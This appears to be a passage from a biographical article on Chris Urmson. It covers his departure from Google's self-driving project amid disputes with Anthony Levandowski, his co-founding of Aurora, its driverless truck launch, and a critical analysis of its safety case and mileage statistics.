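An average group of human drivers would have about a 98% chance of driving 1.8 million miles without a death. Drivers with ten times the average death rate would still have about an 80% chance. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier than average human drivers, Google would have needed about 250 million miles without a death. In mid-2016 the fleet was adding about a million miles a year. The test drivers in the cars further weaken the evidence, because their job was to prevent such crashes.

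Google's simulator covered three million miles a day, and after each crash Google used it to replay the incident with hundreds of variations. Simulated miles can't replace real driving, however, because a simulator can only include behaviour that somebody has thought to model or a car has already recorded.

### Levandowski

Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a self-driving motorcycle in the 2004 desert race, was one of the Google project's founding engineers. He and Urmson disagreed about what to build. Bloomberg Businessweek, in a feature that Gruber (2017) quotes at length, reported that Urmson wanted fully autonomous cars, while Levandowski wanted to sell kits that would make existing cars self-driving. Urmson won the argument, and two former employees said that Levandowski sulked openly. After one dispute with Urmson, he stopped coming to work for months. Another former colleague told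 Bloomberg that Page had insisted on replacing the driver completely. The two accounts are compatible, and Urmson probably would not have won without Page's support.

Urmson and Levandowski also disagreed about who was in charge. Urmson testified about this in August 2017, in a lawsuit against Uber by Waymo, the company that the Google project had become. Jalopnik's *'We Need To Fire Anthony'* quotes his deposition. He said that once it was clear that he, not Levandowski, was leading the project, he worked hard to "mend bridges". He eventually decided that this was "a lost cause" because of what he called Levandowski's manipulations and lack of commitment. When lawyers asked about Levandowski's poor performance reviews from 2013 and 2014, Urmson agreed that they reflected his changing opinion.

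On 4 August 2015 Urmson wrote to colleagues, "We need to fire Anthony Levandowski." Two people had told him that Levandowski was trying to assemble a group of Google employees to sell to Uber as a package. Google kept Levandowski. Internal emails in Transport Topics' *Google Emails Show Internal Concern Over Losing Driverless Lead* show that Page feared losing him to a rival.

Less is known about Levandowski's side, because he invoked his right against self-incrimination and refused to answer nearly all the lawyers' questions. In January 2016 he complained to Page that Google was "losing our tech advantage fast" and that Krafcik was too focused on a deal with Ford. He quit 18 days later and co-founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber soon bought. He argued that proving a self-driving system better than human drivers would be easier on highways than in cities.

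Court records show that Levandowski was in contact with Uber throughout 2015 and had a tentative deal by the end of the year, so Urmson's warning was essentially right. His account of the earlier years deserves more caution because Levandowski was his rival for the leadership. Waymo and Uber settled in 2018. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to one charge of trade-secret theft, was sentenced to 18 months, and received a presidential pardon in January 2021.

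### Leaving Google

According to Reuters' *Google Loses A Top Self-Driving Car Executive* (2016), Urmson announced his departure on Friday 5 August 2016, which was also his last day. Some accounts wrongly date it to December, possibly because the project became a separate company, Waymo, that month. By June 2026 Waymo had 3,871 robotaxis in ten US metropolitan areas and was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week, though in November it suspended freeway rides with no driver or observer aboard after California barred them.

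In his farewell post, Urmson wrote that he was "ready for a fresh challenge" now that the project was moving from research to a product. The New York Times, as quoted in Jalopnik's *The Head Roboticist Of Google's Self-Driving Car Division Is Out*, reported that he was unhappy with the project's direction under Krafcik and had quarrelled with Page about it. Urmson told Bloomberg that he wasn't frustrated with the project's progress, but he would not discuss why he was unhappy.

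He was more open years later, when he told Index Ventures that he had "lost confidence" that Google could make self-driving cars happen. He said Google was a web software company, used to changing direction quickly, while carmakers plan five to seven years ahead. He had pushed for a clearer route to market and a long-term plan but got neither. His account is plausible, but it is also convenient for him, because Aurora promotes itself as working patiently with vehicle makers and Index Ventures is one of its investors.

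One former member of the team attributed the departures to a "seven-year itch". Two other veterans, Dave Ferguson and Jiajun Zhu, left at about the same time to found a company. Others blamed the project's ambition, because full autonomy was taking so long that Google had nothing to sell. Urmson had been the most public advocate of full autonomy. He had said in his TED talk that his team was committed to making sure his elder son, then 11, would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. Waymo opened rides without a safety driver to the public about a year after that date.

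Urmson was already worried seven months before Krafcik arrived, so Krafcik's arrival can't be the whole explanation. In February 2015 he wrote to Page and Brin that "we have stopped playing to win" and that Google was trying only to limit the downside. Uber was hiring people he had wanted to recruit more than a year before, but Google had not let him. Uber's lawyers chose which emails to put before the court, so the emails may not be typical. But this one fits his later account that he had wanted Google to move faster long before it put someone else in charge.

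## Aurora, outside roles and honors, 2017–2026

In autumn 2016, a few months after leaving Google, Urmson flew to Seoul to meet Hyundai, one of several carmakers that wanted to hire him. According to Index Ventures, he wrote in his notebook on the plane that he wanted to "do something hard with good people". The meeting went well, but he decided to start his own company.

Urmson called Drew Bagnell, a friend since graduate school who had worked on Boss and was now at Uber's self-driving unit. Bagnell thought Uber was becoming careless about safety. He flew to California to ask its leaders to change course, failed to persuade them, and told Urmson he was interested. The third founder, Sterling Anderson, had run Tesla's Autopilot programme. Urmson had argued for years that systems like Autopilot would not develop into self-driving cars.

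They founded Aurora in early 2017, with Urmson as chief executive. Its product, the Aurora Driver, is a set of sensors, a computer, software and support services for vehicles built by other companies. The founders wanted to stay independent and to work with vehicle makers instead of competing with them.

The plan looks a little like the one Urmson had opposed at Google, where Levandowski wanted to sell kits for existing cars. But Aurora wanted manufacturers to build vehicles with its system in mind, and it meant to remove the human driver completely. Leaving the vehicles to others saved Aurora a great deal of money, but it also gave the manufacturers a say in when Aurora could remove the driver, which became important in 2025.

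Tesla sued in January 2017, accusing Anderson of taking confidential data and of recruiting colleagues for the new company while he still worked at Tesla, and Urmson of helping him. Less than 18 months earlier, Urmson had made a similar accusation against Levandowski. The parties settled in April 2017 with no damages and no admission of wrongdoing, though such a quick settlement is poor evidence either way about what happened. Aurora paid $100,000 towards an audit of its systems for Tesla material and agreed not to recruit Tesla's staff until February 2018.

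### Trucks first

Aurora originally planned to use the same system to drive cars and trucks. In 2019 Anderson argued for starting with trucks because American trucking was an $800 billion market, it was short of drivers, customers wanted faster delivery, and truckers' on-the-job death rate was ten times the average.

"I fought it at first," Urmson told Index Ventures. He objected less for business reasons than because he cared about moving people. Anderson kept pushing and eventually persuaded him that a system that could safely drive an 80,000-pound (36-tonne) truck at highway speed could drive anything.

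Using the values in Urmson's thesis, a vehicle travelling at 65 mph needs about 100 m to stop, and a loaded truck needs about 160 m. A truck therefore has to detect hazards much further ahead than a city taxi does. In 2019 Aurora bought Blackmore, a Montana company whose lidar measures an object's speed as well as its distance. Urmson later said Aurora's version had a range of more than 400 m, and a truck at 65 mph takes almost 14 seconds to cover 400 m.

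But highways have few cyclists and few unusual encounters, such as someone in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck. Getting a truck to drive well on the interstate solves the problems of range and braking, though it leaves most of the difficulties of city driving unsolved. Aurora's trucks do face some of those difficulties. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) mentions seven miles of ordinary streets between the highway and the destination in Houston.

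### Money and missed dates

In December 2020 Aurora agreed to buy Uber's self-driving unit, where Bagnell had worked. One of the unit's test cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber handed over the unit and $400 million in exchange for about 26% of Aurora.

Aurora went public in November 2021 by merging with Reinvent Technology Partners Y, a shell company that had listed its shares to buy a private business. Reid Hoffman, one of the shell's founders, was already on Aurora's board. The deal raised about $1.8 billion. Aurora told investors that its trucks would start driverless commercial work in late 2023.

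The share price then collapsed. In September 2022 Bloomberg reported on an internal memo in which Urmson set out options for the board, including cutting costs, taking Aurora private, spinning off parts of it, and selling it to Apple or Microsoft. Listing these options did not mean he had chosen one, so the memo is better evidence of his worry about money than of any wish to sell. Aurora stayed independent and raised another $820 million in 2023.

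Aurora repeatedly delayed its launch. In November 2022, the company quoted Urmson as "squarely focused" on a launch by the end of 2024, a year later than originally planned (Aurora, 2022). He repeated the 2024 target to Congress in September 2023. At an investor day in March 2024, Aurora showed its system handling dangerous situations with nobody aboard, and Urmson described driverless deployment as close. By the time Aurora reported its results that autumn, it had moved the date to April 2025, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary*.

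The launch slipped by about 16 months in total, which is modest for this industry. Urmson had promised not to launch before Aurora finished its safety work, so the delay may reflect that promise, but it may also reflect poor forecasting.

### The safety case

In testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 13 September 2023, Urmson described his method for deciding when a truck is ready. Aurora used a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation, rail and medical-device companies had used safety cases for years. Aurora published its safety case framework in August 2021.

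As Urmson (2023) explained it, the argument starts from one claim, that the Aurora Driver is acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- The system is proficient, meaning it drives well when everything works.
- It is fail-safe, so a broken part does not lead to a crash.
- The company keeps improving it, using data from the road.
- It is resilient against misuse, cyberattack and events nobody can prevent.
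- The company is trustworthy, which covers its safety culture, its openness and outside review.

Aurora divides each of these into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. To show that it can maintain its trucks, for instance, it might produce maintenance requirements, procedures and logs. The case is "closed" when the evidence is complete for a particular use, which at first meant driving between Dallas and Houston. Before a truck travels a new route without a driver, Aurora must map the route, test anything unusual about the road in simulation, and extend the case to cover it.

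Urmson contrasted this with reporting miles driven or disengagements, which he said "do not necessarily provide support" for a claim of safety in any specific setting. Seven years earlier, he had cited Google's mileage and crash count to the Senate. He had good reason to change his emphasis, because a truck can drive a very long way without losing a sensor at night in heavy rain, and a safety case requires someone to consider what would happen if it did.

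The weakness is that Aurora writes the claims, collects the evidence and decides when the safety case is complete. It published its framework and claims, which was more than its competitors had done by then, but outsiders can use the list only to check whether something is missing from it. Aurora also had a board of outside safety advisers, including a former head of the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, but the decision to launch remained Aurora's. Urmson asked Congress to keep letting manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as the American system does. The Boss team's worry about "teaching to the test" applies here too, because a safety case can only cover hazards that someone has thought of.

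In his testimony, Urmson described simulations of the fatal crashes involving tractor-trailers on Aurora's Dallas to Houston route from 2018 to 2022, with the Aurora Driver replacing the vehicle that started each crash. He first said Aurora believed its system would have prevented them. A few lines later he dropped that qualification and said none of the crashes "would have occurred". Aurora ran the simulations itself, and although they are a reasonable way to check that the software doesn't repeat known human mistakes, they can't reveal mistakes that only software makes.

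Urmson also told the subcommittee about three incidents that Aurora had reported to NHTSA. In two, debris hit the windscreen, once while a person was driving. In the third, in April 2023, a car veered into an Aurora truck at over 65 mph between Fort Worth and El Paso. The truck's system had detected the car approaching and was moving the truck onto the shoulder. After the car hit, the safety driver took over, slowed down and stopped. Urmson said Aurora had designed the system to do all of this by itself. It may well have been able to, but the incident did not test this because the safety driver took over.

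One of his more mundane requests concerned the warning triangles that federal rules require the driver of a stopped truck to put on the road. A driverless truck has nobody to place them, so Aurora wanted to use flashing lights on the cab instead. It cited its own study of about 7,500 road users, who slowed down or moved over for the lights much as they did for triangles. Regulators refused in December 2024, and Aurora went to court. The regulators granted a waiver in October 2025. Urmson also complained about differing state laws, as he had done before the Senate in 2016.

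### The launch and the observer

Aurora closed its safety case for the Dallas to Houston route and sent out its first commercial load without a driver at the end of April 2025. Aurora calls this the first driverless commercial trucking on US public roads. Urmson rode in the back on that first trip. The front seats were empty, though an observer rode in the back on some early trips.

Aurora ran its trucks with the driver's seat empty for a couple of weeks. Paccar, which makes the Peterbilt trucks, asked for a person in that seat because the trucks contained some prototype parts. In a blog post in May, Urmson said that Aurora was confident this wasn't necessary for safety but had respected the request. The observer would move from the back to the driver's seat but would not drive. Anderson, who had persuaded Urmson to work on trucks, announced the same month that he was leaving for General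 Motors.

In October 2025, Urmson again maintained that the trucks did not need an observer, but that the truck maker was entitled to ask for one (Transport Topics, *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*). On this reading, the technology did not change. The software still does all the driving, and Aurora still counts the miles as driverless.

A sceptic could reasonably say that a truck with someone in the driver's seat looks much like the supervised trucks Aurora had already run for years. The safety case is also open to doubt, because its main claim covers the whole truck, including steering and brakes that Paccar supplied. If Paccar was uneasy about prototype parts, the company that knew those parts best was less convinced of that claim than Aurora was. Paccar may instead have been worried about lawsuits or its reputation, but it is still cautious. Transport Topics'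 *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Preston Feight, said in July 2026 that Paccar had no plans yet to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks. The article also says the request set Aurora's ambitions back somewhat.

An observer in the seat changes little about the driving record unless they touch the controls. Each time they do, they may prevent a crash that would otherwise have been in the record, as Google's test drivers may have done. A count of these interventions would be more useful than the mileage.

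Aurora's business depends on carriers paying for a truck that needs no driver, and an observer is another person to pay. This expense resulted from the founders' decision to rely on vehicle makers, which meant Urmson could disagree with Paccar but could not easily overrule it.

### Towards 200 trucks

Urmson got around the problem by buying trucks from another manufacturer, so for the time being Aurora was converting finished vehicles after all. It bought International LT tractors and hired Roush Industries to fit them with Aurora's second-generation hardware. Aurora planned to run them without the observer that Paccar had requested. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) describes the hardware as cheaper than the first generation and designed to last a million miles.

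Aurora had planned this launch for the second quarter of 2026 and announced it in July. On 29 July Urmson told analysts that 25 trucks were operating, up from five the previous October, and that a handful were the new Internationals. He expected 20 to 25 Internationals by the end of September and a couple of hundred trucks in all by the end of December. In its results that month, Aurora (2026) quoted him as expecting "hundreds of driverless trucks on the road this year".

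That schedule leaves nearly all the growth to the last three months. Even if every older truck keeps running, Aurora needs at least 155 more between October and December to reach 200, or more than 50 a month. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Roush aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, or about 83 a month. On those numbers, Aurora could meet its goal, but only if Roush reaches most of that rate early in the quarter.

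Customers seem to want the trucks. Trucking Dive reported in spring 2026 that the carrier Hirschbach planned to own 500 of them. It also reported a Dallas to Houston service for the food distributor McLane, with an observer on board, and a new 200-mile route to Oklahoma City with Volvo. Volvo plans to start driverless operations with its own factory-built trucks in early 2027. Aurora expects the supplier Aumovio to begin making a third, cheaper generation of hardware later that year.

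Aurora still spends far more on research than it earns from freight. In the second quarter of 2026, it had $2 million in revenue, spent $211 million on research and development, and lost $270 million. It forecast $8 million in revenue for the fourth quarter. In October, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Aurora expected revenue in 2027 to be 150% above its late-2026 level.

### What the mileage can show

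The mileage totals all come from Aurora. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported more than 100,000 driverless miles by early October 2025, with no collisions "attributed" to the Aurora Driver. The *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported more than 250,000 by January 2026, and Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026) gave 440,000 as of June. Almost all of those miles must have had an observer in the cab, since the new trucks only arrived that summer. Aurora described its growth over the winter as accelerating, but the totals work out to roughly 40,000 miles a month both before and after January.

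Urmson told the House that American trucks have about 500,000 crashes a year and drive 195 billion miles, which works out to one crash every 390,000 miles. As a rough comparison, ordinary trucks at that rate would have about a 77% chance of driving 100,000 miles without any crash, whoever was at fault, and about a 32% chance of driving 440,000 miles without one. A footnote to his testimony gives 300 billion miles instead of 195 billion, which would make a clean record even less remarkable. Highways also have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Aurora itself decided which collisions to attribute to its system.

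Deaths are much rarer. The testimony's figure of 5,800 deaths a year in large-truck crashes works out to one every 34 million miles. Aurora would therefore need to drive about 100 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its trucks were less deadly than average. By June, it had driven less than half a percent of that distance.

Unlike Google's test fleet, a freight business could reach 100 million miles fairly soon. If 200 trucks each drove 200,000 miles a year, a round number that assumes they rarely stop, they would get there in two and a half years. Within weeks, they would have driven enough to compare ordinary crash rates. If a person in the cab could take over, though, the results would not reflect the Aurora Driver alone. For now, the argument that the trucks are safe rests mostly on the safety case, as Urmson told Congress it should.

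### Other roles and honors

Besides running Aurora and chairing its board, Urmson has served on the dean's advisory board of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science and on the board of Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company that works on the safety of autonomous systems. Edge Case also had a connection to Aurora, since one of its engineers, Victoria Chibuogu Nneji, was among Aurora's outside safety advisers in 2023.

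By the time of his House testimony, Urmson had more than 150 patents and more than 50 publications. The Automotive Hall of Fame gave him its Mobility Innovator Award in 2024, the year before Aurora hauled its first commercial load without a driver.
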